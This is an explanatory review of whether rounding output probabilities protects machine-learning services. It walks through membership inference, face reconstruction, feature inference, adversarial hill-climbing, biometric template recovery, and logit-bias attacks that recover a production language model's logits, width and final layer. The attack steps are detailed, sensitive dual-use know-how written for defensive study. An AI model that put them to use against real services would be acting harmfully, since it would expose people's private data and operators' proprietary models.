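An attacker may need only a few answers, and no copy of the model, to tell whether a person's record was in the training set or to work out facts that another organisation supplied about them. With more queries, an attacker may be able to reconstruct someone's face. Rounding can stop attacks that depend on small differences between probabilities, but it barely affects most others.

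### A test on one number

Classifiers tend to be more confident about records in their training data than about new ones. In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker submits a record whose correct class they know and reads the confidence for that class. If that confidence is above some threshold, they guess that the record was in the training set.

Rounding barely affects this test, because the attacker needs to know only whether the confidence is above the threshold. If confidences are rounded to one decimal, the attacker can still set the threshold at any bin edge from 0.05 to 0.95. An attacker who would have chosen 0.93 has to use 0.95 instead, which changes the guess only for records with confidences between the two.

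Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested a version that uses the whole confidence vector. The attacker trains several shadow models to imitate the target, using training data the attacker chose. The attacker then trains another classifier to tell the shadow models' answers on their training records from their answers on other records, and applies it to the target's answers.

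The targets were two small neural networks with 100 classes each, one classifying shoppers' purchase histories and the other classifying hospital stays in Texas. The table shows how often the attacker correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the service returns | Purchases | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92% | 83% |
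| Three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| One decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Top three classes with probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Top class with its probability | 89% | 82% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

Rounding to three decimals did not change the attack's accuracy, and rounding to one lowered it by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Returning only the label lowered it more, especially for purchases, but the attacker still did much better than chance. Shokri and colleagues explain that the attack still works because the model, when it makes mistakes, assigns training records and other records to different wrong classes.

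L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, limited the attack more than rounding did. On purchases, it lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's accuracy to 53% but made the model 3 points less accurate than with no penalty.

Models with fewer classes revealed less about their training data even before rounding. Shokri and colleagues also attacked purchase models they had trained on Google's service. Of the records they flagged as training data, 93.5% were flagged correctly when the model had 100 classes, but only 50.5% when it had two, which is hardly better than guessing.

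### When confidences round to 1.00

Average accuracy can make a membership attack look more useful than it is. At full precision, the attack on the purchase network found practically every member but wrongly flagged about 15% of non-members as members. If 1% of the people an attacker checks were in the training set, only about 6% of those flagged would be members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore argues for judging attacks by how many members they find when the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) is very low. At a rate of 0.1%, the simple threshold test found essentially no members for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the photograph collections from the copying experiments. The paper's likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) found 8.4% of members for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for CIFAR-100.

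LiRA allows for the fact that some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in the training data and half without, and queries each one. They convert each confidence p for the correct class to

ln(p / (1 − p))

The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the values from each half of the shadow models, then checks which curve better fits the target's answer.

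As with logit gaps, when probabilities are rounded to two decimals, all converted values above 5.29 are returned as 1.00. Suppose that models trained without a certain record give converted values around 6, models trained with it give values around 9, and each group's values have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker guesses "member" when the answer is high enough.

| Output | Answer that counts as "member" | Chance of this answer if the record was in the training set | Chance if it wasn't |
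|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | above 0.99989 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Four decimals | 1.0000 | 18% | 0.005% |
| Three decimals | 1.000 | 92% | 5.5% |
| Two decimals | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 76% |

Rounding to two decimals makes the test useless for this record, because the service would probably return 1.00 whether or not the record was in the training data. Three decimals give the attacker useful evidence, and four make the attacker nearly certain in some cases. These results are calculated for a hypothetical record. As of 2026, measurements of how rounding affects attacks at such low false-positive rates are hard to find.

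Rounding protects people with unusual records much less, and they may be the most exposed to membership inference because outliers can have an outsized effect on a model. A model that has never seen such a record may give its correct class a probability of only 0.27, while a model trained on it gives 0.98. With the same spread as before, a service that rounds to one decimal would return 1.0 about 85% of the time if the record was in the training set and 0.004% of the time if it wasn't.

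An attacker can adapt LiRA to rounding by counting how often the shadow models give each rounded answer, instead of fitting bell curves. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes LiRA more generally, as a comparison of how likely the observed output is with and without the record in the training data.

LiRA may be less of a threat in practice than its published results suggest. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that standard methods for reducing overfitting weakened the attack significantly, and that starting from a pretrained model weakened it further. The attacker's positive guesses were often much less reliable when at most 10% of the candidates were members and the attacker had to choose thresholds using only shadow models.

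The attack also takes a lot of computation. Jebreel and Sánchez allowed the attacker 256 shadow models. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), LiRA does little better than guessing with only two shadow models.

### Membership from labels alone

An attacker who sees only 1.00, or no probability at all, can learn more by altering the record. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) both replace the confidence with the record's distance from the decision boundary, which is how much the record has to change before the model changes its label. Training records usually need a larger change than other records. The attacker measures this distance with a search much like the one for bin edges.

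*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that a standard search method failed to find the shortest distance to the decision boundary for more than half of the records. A version that first tried every other class as a target succeeded for almost all records. When combined with a comparison to neighbouring points, this version found more training-set members at low false-positive rates.

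*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of queries per record from about 6,000 to one. The attacker trains their own models on similar data and uses them to alter the record just enough that a model not trained on it should give it a different label. The attacker then sends the altered record to the target model. If the label stays the same, they conclude that the original was in the training set.

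On CIFAR-100, this attack found 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier label-only attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 18.9%, compared with 2.7%. The results at 0.1% are imprecise because Peng and colleagues tested only 1,000 non-members, so that rate means a single false positive.

Rounding can't stop an attack that uses only labels if the service still returns the correct label. Peng and colleagues found that MemGuard, a defence that alters confidences to mislead membership attacks, has the same weakness and had no effect on their attack.

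### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion usually recovers an input that is typical of a class, not a particular training record. When Shokri and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the recovered images were unrecognisable or, at best, vaguely like the average of a class. Face recognition models are more vulnerable to inversion because each class is one person.

Fredrikson and colleagues ran their face-recovery attack on classifiers trained on photographs of 40 people. The attacker starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in the target person's name. An attacker who can't see the model's parameters has to work out how to adjust the pixels by changing each one slightly and querying the service, which takes about two queries per pixel for each round of adjustments.

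Of the three types of model tested, the simplest, softmax regression, gave the clearest reconstructed faces. When the attacker had full access to the model, people who saw the reconstructed image picked the right person from a set of photographs up to 87% of the time. Images reconstructed from queries alone looked identical to those made with full access.

When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the confidences, the face their attack reconstructed was no longer recognisable at a step of 0.05, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image. A likely reason is that the model gives each of the 40 people a confidence of around 0.025 for a blank image, which rounds to 0.0 with a step of 0.1. Changing one pixel slightly leaves the rounded confidence at 0.0, so the attacker can't tell which changes raise the true confidence.

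An attacker who expects rounding could alter many pixels at once, by larger amounts, until the rounded answer changes. They could also train a surrogate on the rounded answers and reconstruct the face from the surrogate, whose probabilities they can read in full. Without tests of such attacks, the result doesn't show that a rounding step of 0.1 is safe.

### Working out another organisation's data

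Sometimes the attacker knows the model but only part of the input. In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together without sharing those facts. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of a bank that knows applicants' ages and incomes and a financial technology company that knows their deposits and online shopping. The bank tries to work out the other company's data from the predictions it receives.

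If the logits are linear in the features, the log of the ratio of two probabilities gives the bank a linear equation in the unknown features. A model with c classes provides c − 1 such equations, enough to find up to c − 1 unknown features exactly. On a dataset with 11 classes and 48 features, Luo and colleagues recovered 10 unknown features without error, using one prediction per person.

In the worked example, an applicant has deposits of 8,000 and an online shopping figure of 3, and the model has three classes. The table shows what the bank would calculate at different levels of rounding.

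| Reported probabilities | Deposits | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.867, 0.084, 0.049 | 8,012 | 3.0 |
| 0.87, 0.08, 0.05 | 8,218 | 2.1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | no solution | no solution |

Rounding to one decimal leaves a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the attack has no solution. If the bank replaced the zero with 0.001, it would calculate deposits of 3,942 and a shopping figure of 111. Because the attack uses logarithms, it is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities, which rounding changes most in relative terms.

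Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on two datasets. Rounding to three decimals had only a small effect on the equation-solving attack, while rounding to one decimal made its estimates worse than random guesses. A bank that expected rounding could at least avoid absurd estimates by treating 0.0 as "anything below 0.05" and looking for all the values that fit.

Their other attack was insensitive to rounding. The bank collects predictions for many people and trains a neural network, the generator, to guess each person's missing features from the features the bank already has and some random numbers. The bank runs each completed record through the shared model and adjusts the generator to bring the result closer to the reported prediction.

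The equation-solving attack relies on the exact digits of a single prediction, so one rounding error can ruin the estimate. The generator learns patterns across thousands of predictions, such as that people with high incomes tend to have large deposits, and these patterns remain after rounding.

The generator also takes the bank's own features as input, and rounding doesn't change those. In a test on bank marketing data with 40% of the features unknown, the generator's mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Without the bank's own features, the error rose to 0.17.

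### Hiding the sizes but keeping the order

Luo and colleagues rule out differential privacy as protection for the input, since the model would have to give almost the same prediction for everyone. Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, instead propose altering the scores at random while preserving the order of the classes. In one version, a trusted coordinator replaces each probability p with

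p(1 + σu) − 2/K

where K is the number of classes and σ sets the strength of the defence. The number u is random, and the coordinator draws it from a higher part of the range between 0 and 1 for classes with higher probabilities. This keeps the classes in order.

For the email with probabilities (0.47, 0.36, 0.17), a σ of 4.8 and typical values of u give (1.68, 0.56, −0.36). The predicted class is still correct, but the numbers are no longer probabilities, so a customer can't use them to hold every message with a risk above 3%.

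Madabushi and colleagues tested PRIVEE and rounding as defenses against the generator attack on five datasets. At the middle of three attack strengths, rounding to one decimal place changed the attacker's mean squared error by 0.01 or less. The basic version of PRIVEE raised the error from 0.10 to 20.5 on handwritten digits and from 0.01 to 1.6 on CIFAR-100.

These increases probably overstate the protection. If features run from 0 to 1, as in Luo and colleagues' tests, an attacker who guesses 0.5 every time has an error of at most 0.25. An error of 20 means the attack is producing values outside that range, which an attacker would notice and could replace with better guesses.

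Another attack adjusts guessed features until they reproduce the reported scores. The effect of rounding on it is hard to interpret, because rounding to one decimal more than tripled the attack's error on handwritten digits but halved it on CIFAR-100. Madabushi and colleagues left out the equation-solving attack because it needs unaltered scores. Rounding had stopped that attack in Luo and colleagues' tests.

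An attacker who knows how PRIVEE works can partly undo it. The order of the classes reveals which part of the range each u came from, which narrows down what the original probability could have been. In the email example, a released score of 1.68 means the probability was between 0.41 and 0.56. Rounding to one decimal would have placed it between 0.45 and 0.55, which is only slightly more informative. The ranges for the other two classes are about twice as wide as with rounding.

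Repeating the query narrows the ranges further, since the coordinator draws new random numbers each time. Madabushi and colleagues show that the attacker should keep the lowest score for each class, because it comes from the smallest u and the attacker knows how small u can be. The error then shrinks in proportion to the number of queries. After 100 repeats, the attacker would know the top probability in the email example to within about 0.002 on average. Madabushi and colleagues therefore recommend detecting repeated inputs and limiting how often anyone can submit them.

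## Steering an input with rounded scores

Scores can guide an attacker towards an input that gets the answer they want. In a method called hill climbing, the attacker changes the input slightly, keeps the change if the score moves the right way, and repeats. A spammer can use this to get a phishing message past a filter, and an impostor can use it to make a picture that a face recognition system accepts as someone else. Rounding stops the simplest version of the search because it hides the effect of most small changes, but it doesn't stop versions designed to work with rounded scores.

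### Plateaus and edges

Suppose a filter with two classes gives a message a logit gap of 2.0 in favour of phishing, which is a probability of 0.881. A spammer has three possible edits, each of which lowers the gap by 0.1. With exact probabilities, the spammer sees the score fall to 0.870, 0.858 and 0.846 as the edits are added one after another. With probabilities rounded to one decimal, the filter still returns 0.9 after two edits and returns 0.8 only after the third. A spammer who tests each edit separately and discards any that leaves the score unchanged would discard all three, because each one alone still returns 0.9.

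Plateaus are widest where the model is most confident, which is often where an attack begins. From a logit gap of 8, an attacker must lower the gap by 0.40 to change the returned probability if it is rounded to three decimals, and by 5.06 if it is rounded to one.

Larger changes can move the rounded score. If the spammer makes all three edits at once, the score drops to 0.8. But the drop reflects only their combined effect, and some of the edits might do nothing or raise the score. The spammer could also keep edits that leave the rounded score unchanged and try more until it changes, but this may take many queries.

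A more efficient method is to move the message next to a bin edge before testing edits. Suppose the spammer pads the message with random text until the gap is 1.74. The probability is then 0.851, just above the edge at 0.85, and any edit that lowers the gap by at least 0.01 changes the answer from 0.9 to 0.8. The spammer can test edits one by one, keep the useful ones and then delete the padding.

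### Biometric match scores

Researchers studied this problem in face recognition long before prediction services were common. A biometric system stores a template, a compact numerical description of a person's face or fingerprint. It gives each new image a match score, which rises with the image's similarity to the template. An attacker who can submit images and read the scores can rebuild the original image by hill climbing, although vendors claimed that nobody could rebuild it from a template.

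Adler tested rounding as a defence in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (2004). BioAPI, an industry standard for biometric software, had recommended rounding three years earlier on the grounds that returning only discrete increments of score "eliminates this method of attack", according to the passage quoted in Adler's slides for the paper.

The ordinary search starts with whichever of several random faces scores best against the target. It then adds or subtracts eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark extracted from a collection of face photographs. Any public collection will do, even if no one in it looks like the target. At each step the search picks an eigenface at random, tries several amounts of it and keeps the amount with the highest score. When the scores are rounded, most of these amounts get the same score.

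Adler's modified search keeps the picture's score next to a bin edge. The program picks one quarter of the picture to improve and adds random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter. It uses repeated halving to find the smallest amount of noise that lowers the rounded score by one level. A small improvement in the chosen quarter can then bring the rounded score back up. The program keeps the best change and removes the noise. This works because face recognition software roughly adds up the matching features, so the quarters contribute almost independently to the score.

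Adler ran the search on a commercial face recognition program, using five target images and three rounding steps measured on the program's own scale. For a representative image, the table shows the estimated probability, given the match score, that the rebuilt picture and the target show the same person. This probability was 0.229 at the start.

| Rounding step | Probability of a genuine match after the search |
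|---|---|
| 0.001 (effectively no rounding) | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | 0.978 |

Even at the coarsest step, all five pictures exceeded 0.95. Rounding slowed the search, though, and a picture made at the coarsest step would still fail against a system set to accept only 1% of impostors. Adler stopped each search after 3,000 rounds and expected longer searches to do better.

Each run took 135,000 comparisons, or about two hours on a desktop computer of the time. That is practical for someone who has the template and the matching software, as Adler assumed the attacker does. A login system that locks an account after a few failures would stop the search much earlier.

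*From Scores to Face Templates* (Mohanty, Sarkar and Kasturi, 2007) describes an attack that collects match scores for images chosen in advance and solves equations for the target's template, rather than hill climbing. At three levels of rounding, it successfully impersonated the target 69%, 68% and 49% of the time. Only the coarsest rounding reduced the success rate much. This is probably because the images differed widely from one another, so their scores spanned many levels and rounding added only a small error to each equation.

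### When the system only accepts or rejects

A biometric system can also return only whether the match succeeded, not the score. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2025) showed how to recover a template from these yes-or-no results, even if the system keeps the template encrypted while comparing it.

The templates in their tests are lists of 512 numbers, which one can treat as points in a space with 512 dimensions. The system accepts any point within a fixed distance of the stored one, so the accepted points fill a sphere with the stored template at its centre. The attacker finds the centre as follows:

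1. They submit other people's templates until the system accepts one by mistake. This takes about 100 attempts if the system accepts 1% of strangers, or 1,000 if it accepts 0.1%.
2. From that point they move in a random direction until they are outside the sphere, then use 20 halvings to locate its surface. They repeat this for 513 directions.
3. All 513 surface points are equally far from the centre. Subtracting one of the distance equations from the others leaves 512 linear equations, which determine the template.

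The attacker needs about 10,360 attempts in total against the laxer system and 11,260 against the stricter one, compared with 513 when exact distances are available. Hiding the score therefore multiplies the number of attempts by a little over 20, much like the search for bin edges in a linear model.

Rahimi and colleagues then used an image generator to turn the templates into face images. The system under attack accepted at least 99% of these when it compared them with the original photograph. When a different recognition network compared them with another photograph of the same person, it accepted between 34% and 80%.

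The attacker has to submit templates directly instead of showing a face to a camera, which may require control of the sensor. They also need to make more than 10,000 attempts without being locked out.

### Finding inputs that a classifier gets wrong

An attacker can use the same kind of search to make small changes to a picture until a classifier mislabels it. In most tests, each pixel may change by only a few percent of its range, so the picture still looks the same to a person. The attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, until it becomes negative and the label changes.

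One approach is random search. The Square attack, which many researchers use to test defences, changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that lower the margin. The other approach estimates the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest. The attacker moves the input x a distance μ in a random direction u and calculates

(J(x + μu) − J(x)) / μ × u

where J is the margin. They average this over many directions and move the input the opposite way to the result.

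Rounding makes the choice of μ important. Suppose the service rounds the margin to steps of 0.01, and the margin's true slope in some direction is 0.5. If the attacker moves the input by μ = 0.001, they usually measure a slope of zero, but they measure 10 if the move crosses a bin edge. A larger μ reduces the error, as it does for an attacker who measures slopes to recover weights.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker is in effect measuring a smoothed version of the margin. Smoothing turns the steps in the rounded scores back into a slope, provided that some of the moves change the rounded score. But if μ is too large, the average covers inputs too different from the original to show which way to move.

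Measurements of how rounding affects these attacks are hard to find. Three papers from 2026 propose other ways to change the scores and compare these methods against added noise and earlier score-altering defences, but not against rounding.

### Scores that point the wrong way

The newer defences build on AAA, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. Like rounding, AAA divides the margin, measured in logits, into intervals. Rounding keeps the reported value constant within each interval, whereas the linear version of AAA raises the reported margin as the true one falls, then drops it sharply at the start of the next interval.

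An attacker who knows this can look for changes that raise the reported margin. A second version of AAA adds a sine wave to the margin, so the slope is right in some places and wrong in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) both describe attacks that defeated this version on many images by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalled. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, this took about 2,900 queries per successful attack, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack.

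Within each interval, Dashed Line Defense switches many times between two lines that set the returned margin. In the lowest interval, with the settings that Fu and colleagues tested, the true margin runs from 0 to 6. As the true margin falls, the upper line falls from 6 to 1.8 and the lower line rises from 0 to 1.8. An attacker who lands on the lower line sees a very low margin, and further progress within the interval then appears to raise it.

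Fu and colleagues' most successful attack on this defence was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts changes that seem to make things worse. It fooled one defended classifier on 39.1% of images. Without the defence, it fooled the same classifier on only 41.9% of images, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary attack. The result is therefore better evidence that the annealing attack is weak than that the defence is strong.

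A more basic problem with the defence is that an attacker who knows its settings can undo the change exactly, which isn't possible with rounding. The two lines cover separate ranges, so the attacker can tell from the reported margin which line it came from. In the lowest interval, a reported 4.3 must come from the upper line, where the true margin is 3.57, and a reported 1.2 must come from the lower line, where it is 2.0.

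**Random Logit Scaling** multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order but changes their probabilities a lot. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the email with probabilities of 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04 could get a top probability anywhere from 0.52 to 0.9997.

Averaging ten answers for each input raised the attacker's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. A better attack may be possible, because dividing one logit gap by another cancels the multiplier. In the email example, the top logit exceeds the other two by 0.8 and 2.7, so the ratio of these gaps is 0.296 whatever multiplier the service draws. The ratio reaches zero when the top two classes tie, so an attacker with exact scores and at least three classes could use it to guide the search. Rounding the scaled probabilities would often hide the ratio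 by turning the smallest one into zero.

**Gradient Confusion Defense** changes the probabilities it returns for each query so that their apparent slope points away from the true one. It keeps the predicted class, aims to limit the total change to 0.5, and adds about 15% to query time. The changes aren't random, so averaging repeated answers doesn't remove them.

The table shows the percentage of images on which the Square attack succeeded. The tests used different classifiers and query limits, so rows from different papers aren't directly comparable.

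| Defence | Tested by | No defence | Ordinary attack | Strongest adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, linear | Fu and colleagues | 98.4 | 26.6 | 77.8 |
| AAA, sine | Fu and colleagues | 98.4 | 47.6 | 63.2 |
| AAA, sine | Dashtbani and colleagues | 100 | 45.8 | 81.4 |
| Dashed Line Defense | Fu and colleagues | 98.4 | 27.7 | 39.1 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Dashtbani and colleagues | 100 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
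| Gradient Confusion Defense | Javeri and colleagues | 97.9 | 33.8 | 30.1 |

Javeri and colleagues report that adapted attacks succeeded least often against their defence, at 30.1%, compared with 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 40.5% against AAA. But the ordinary attack fooled their defended classifier more often than either adapted attack did. Including the ordinary attack in the comparison reduces their lead over Random Logit Scaling to about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test on 1,000 images.

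### Attacks that need only the label

Rounding and these score-altering defences don't change the predicted label, so they don't affect attackers who use only labels. These attackers usually start from a heavily altered picture that the classifier already gets wrong, then move it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

This takes thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores, according to Chen and colleagues, who proposed AAA. At Amazon's 2016 price, 5,000 queries would cost 50 cents. Coarse rounding can push an attacker towards the label-only method, but it can't make the attack need more queries than that method does. The extra queries matter mainly if the operator limits how many each customer can send, or looks for long runs of nearly identical inputs.

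## Token probabilities from language models

A language model service returns each chosen token and, if the customer asks, the log-probabilities of the K most likely tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Rounding these log-probabilities does little to protect the model if customers can also adjust its logits, because they can then recover the logits almost exactly from the chosen tokens alone.

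### What services return

In late November 2026, customers could request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*. Support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The page doesn't specify any rounding.

In 2025, Google announced a similar feature for its Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. The maximum is again 20, according to pub.dev's programming reference page *logprobs property*. A developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface had no setting for the feature.

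Even without probabilities, an ordered list of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to 332 bits of information, compared with 16.6 bits for a single token. Real lists hold far less because likely tokens are often easy to guess. Rounding the probabilities removes none of this information unless the service also stops listing tied tokens in their true order.

### How logit bias exposes the other tokens

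Logit bias lets a customer add a number to a chosen token's logit before the service computes the output. OpenAI's page gives a range of −100 to 100. Customers use logit bias to ban certain words or limit answers to a few options. Google Cloud's list of generation settings includes log-probabilities but no logit bias.

An attacker can use logit bias to bring any token into the top K. A token whose logit is 12 below that of the most likely token has a probability of at most about six in a million, so the service would normally leave it off the list. Adding a bias of 12 to its logit makes the two tokens equally likely.

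In the most precise attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the service returns the top five log-probabilities. The attacker adds the same large bias B to four tokens, so that these four and the usual leader, R, fill the list. Log-probabilities differ by the same amounts as the biased logits, so the original gap for each token i is

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

where y_R and y_i are the log-probabilities that the service returns. Each query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

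If the service rounds log-probabilities to a step of Δ, the gap between any two is off by at most Δ. The attacker can reduce this error by searching for a bin edge, the point where the rounded value changes. This is easy here because the attacker can change the logit bias by tiny amounts.

The attacker doesn't need log-probabilities. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, the service always chooses the token with the highest logit. The attacker can raise another token's bias until the service chooses that token instead. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two logits.

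A faster version adjusts the biases of up to 300 tokens at once. If the service chooses token k, the attacker knows that k's logit plus its bias is at least as high as every other token's. The attacker combines these inequalities to narrow the range for each logit. The attacker then sets the next biases so that all the tokens have a similar chance of being chosen, which makes each answer as informative as possible.

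The table shows the results. By the paper's conversion, 18 bits corresponds to a logit error of about four millionths, and 23 bits to about one ten-millionth.

| What the service returns | What the attacker does | Bits per logit | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Raises four tokens at a time | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top log-probability | Lowers one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
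| Chosen token only | Searches for one token's gap at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Adjusts many tokens together | 18.0 | 3.7 |

These results show a limit on what rounding can achieve. A service still returns the chosen token however coarsely it rounds, so the attacker can ignore the numbers and use the last method. That method takes about 15 times as many queries as using exact log-probabilities and still gives 18 bits.

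Rounding could stop the attack in the second row, which assumes the service allows only biases of 0 and −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the lowered token's probability. If that probability is one in a million, the top token's log-probability rises by only 0.0000006. Rounding to two decimals would hide this unless the value was almost exactly on a rounding boundary. According to the paper, no practical service would restrict logit bias so tightly.

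### How a model's outputs reveal its width

An attacker who has recovered the logits for many prompts can find the model's hidden dimension, or width. The width h is the length of the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final layer. The final layer produces the logits by multiplying this list by a matrix W, which has one row per token and h columns. Companies often keep the width secret because it gives a rough idea of how many parameters the model has.

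The logits for every prompt are a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If the width h is 2, for example, the logits for any third prompt are a weighted sum of the logits for the first two, provided that those two aren't multiples of each other. This holds even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

The attacker puts the logits into a table with one column per prompt. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stops. Log-probabilities work almost as well, because they differ from the logits only by a constant for each prompt. These constants can raise the rank by at most one, and subtracting each column's average removes them.

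In practice, small numerical errors prevent the columns from being exact combinations of one another, so the attacker computes the table's singular values, which measure how much the data vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first h are large and the rest are close to zero, so the attacker estimates h by finding the sharpest drop.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Finding the width cost about $1 for ada (1,024) and about $2 for babbage (2,048). It cost $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5, whose widths OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish.

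The same data reveal the final layer itself, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation. Extracting it cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently applied the same idea to gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank. Their guess is less certain than the results OpenAI confirmed.

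### When rounding would hide the width

If a service returned the log-probability of every token, rounded to a step of Δ, and did not allow logit bias, an attacker could collect a table L + E, where L holds the exact log-probabilities and E the rounding errors. The table would have one row for each of the V tokens and one column for each of the n prompts.

If the errors are evenly spread, their standard deviation is Δ/√12. The largest singular value of a big table of independent random numbers is roughly their standard deviation times (√n + √V). The rounding errors therefore have singular values of up to about

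(Δ/√12)(√n + √V)

Adding E to L changes each singular value by at most this amount. True singular values well above it can still be detected, but those well below it can't be distinguished from the errors. According to random-matrix theory, the exact cut-off is somewhat lower, so the formula slightly overstates the protection.

For 5,000 prompts and 100,000 tokens, the limits are:

| Rounding step in the log-probability | Largest singular value from rounding |
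|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 112 |

For comparison, suppose log-probabilities typically differ from their average by 2, and this variation is spread evenly over 4,096 directions. Each true singular value would then be about 700, and even rounding to whole numbers wouldn't hide the model's width.

Real models use some directions much more than others. At a step of 0.1, rounding would hide a direction about 60 times weaker than this average. If it hid only a few directions, the attacker would slightly underestimate the width but could still guess the nearest round number. Even without rounding, the attack gave a width of 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, because the model was effectively using only 757 directions.

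More prompts also help the attacker. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 prompts would make the true singular values about 3.2 times as large but the limit only 1.4 times as large. The formula is less reliable at very coarse steps, where the rounding errors no longer behave like independent random numbers.

Logit bias removes most of this protection because it lets an attacker recover each logit far more precisely than the service reports it. An error of 0.000004 corresponds to a limit of about 0.0004.

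### Noise in the logits

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also tested random noise as a defence. Noise has about the same effect on the singular values as rounding with a step 3.5 times the noise's standard deviation. The researchers added noise to logits they had recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then measured the error in the extracted final layer. More noise made extraction less accurate but would also make the model less useful. The researchers didn't measure how much noise would hide the model's width.

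Adding noise to the logits is harder to get around than rounding the output. The researchers assumed that a repeated prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging doesn't help. The service would also add the noise before the logit bias, so an attacker who searched for the exact gap would find only the noisy gap. An operator could get a similar effect by rounding the logits before adding the bias. The limit in the table would then apply even to an attacker who uses logit bias, although rounding could occasionally change which token the model outputs.

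Storing the model's weights at low precision doesn't hide its width. The researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found the same width with the same number of queries each time, because the final layer has only h columns at any precision.

An operator can also disguise the model's width. The researchers added extra directions to GPT-2 Small's final layer and fed them random numbers. These directions were too weak to noticeably affect the model's predictions, but they made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

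### What providers changed

The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack before publishing, and both companies changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Among other changes, the researchers suggested forbidding customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the output.

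Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the high cost of attacks that use only the chosen token. They argued that this cost falls sharply once someone has collected about h full outputs, because every later output is a combination of those, and the attacker needs only about h of its logits to calculate the rest. One person could collect the full outputs, which is the expensive step, and share them.

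OpenAI's reference page still lists both logit bias and log-probabilities, but it doesn't specify whether the bias affects the returned log-probabilities. The attack that needs the fewest queries requires that it does. The attack on chosen tokens needs only the bias.

Removing logit bias would be effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful feature. An operator can also limit the number of queries. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user quoted an error message, received after three calls, about a daily cap on requests with log-probabilities.

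### Rounding inside the computer

Even exact log-probabilities reveal the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) found that floating-point rounding can reveal this constant.

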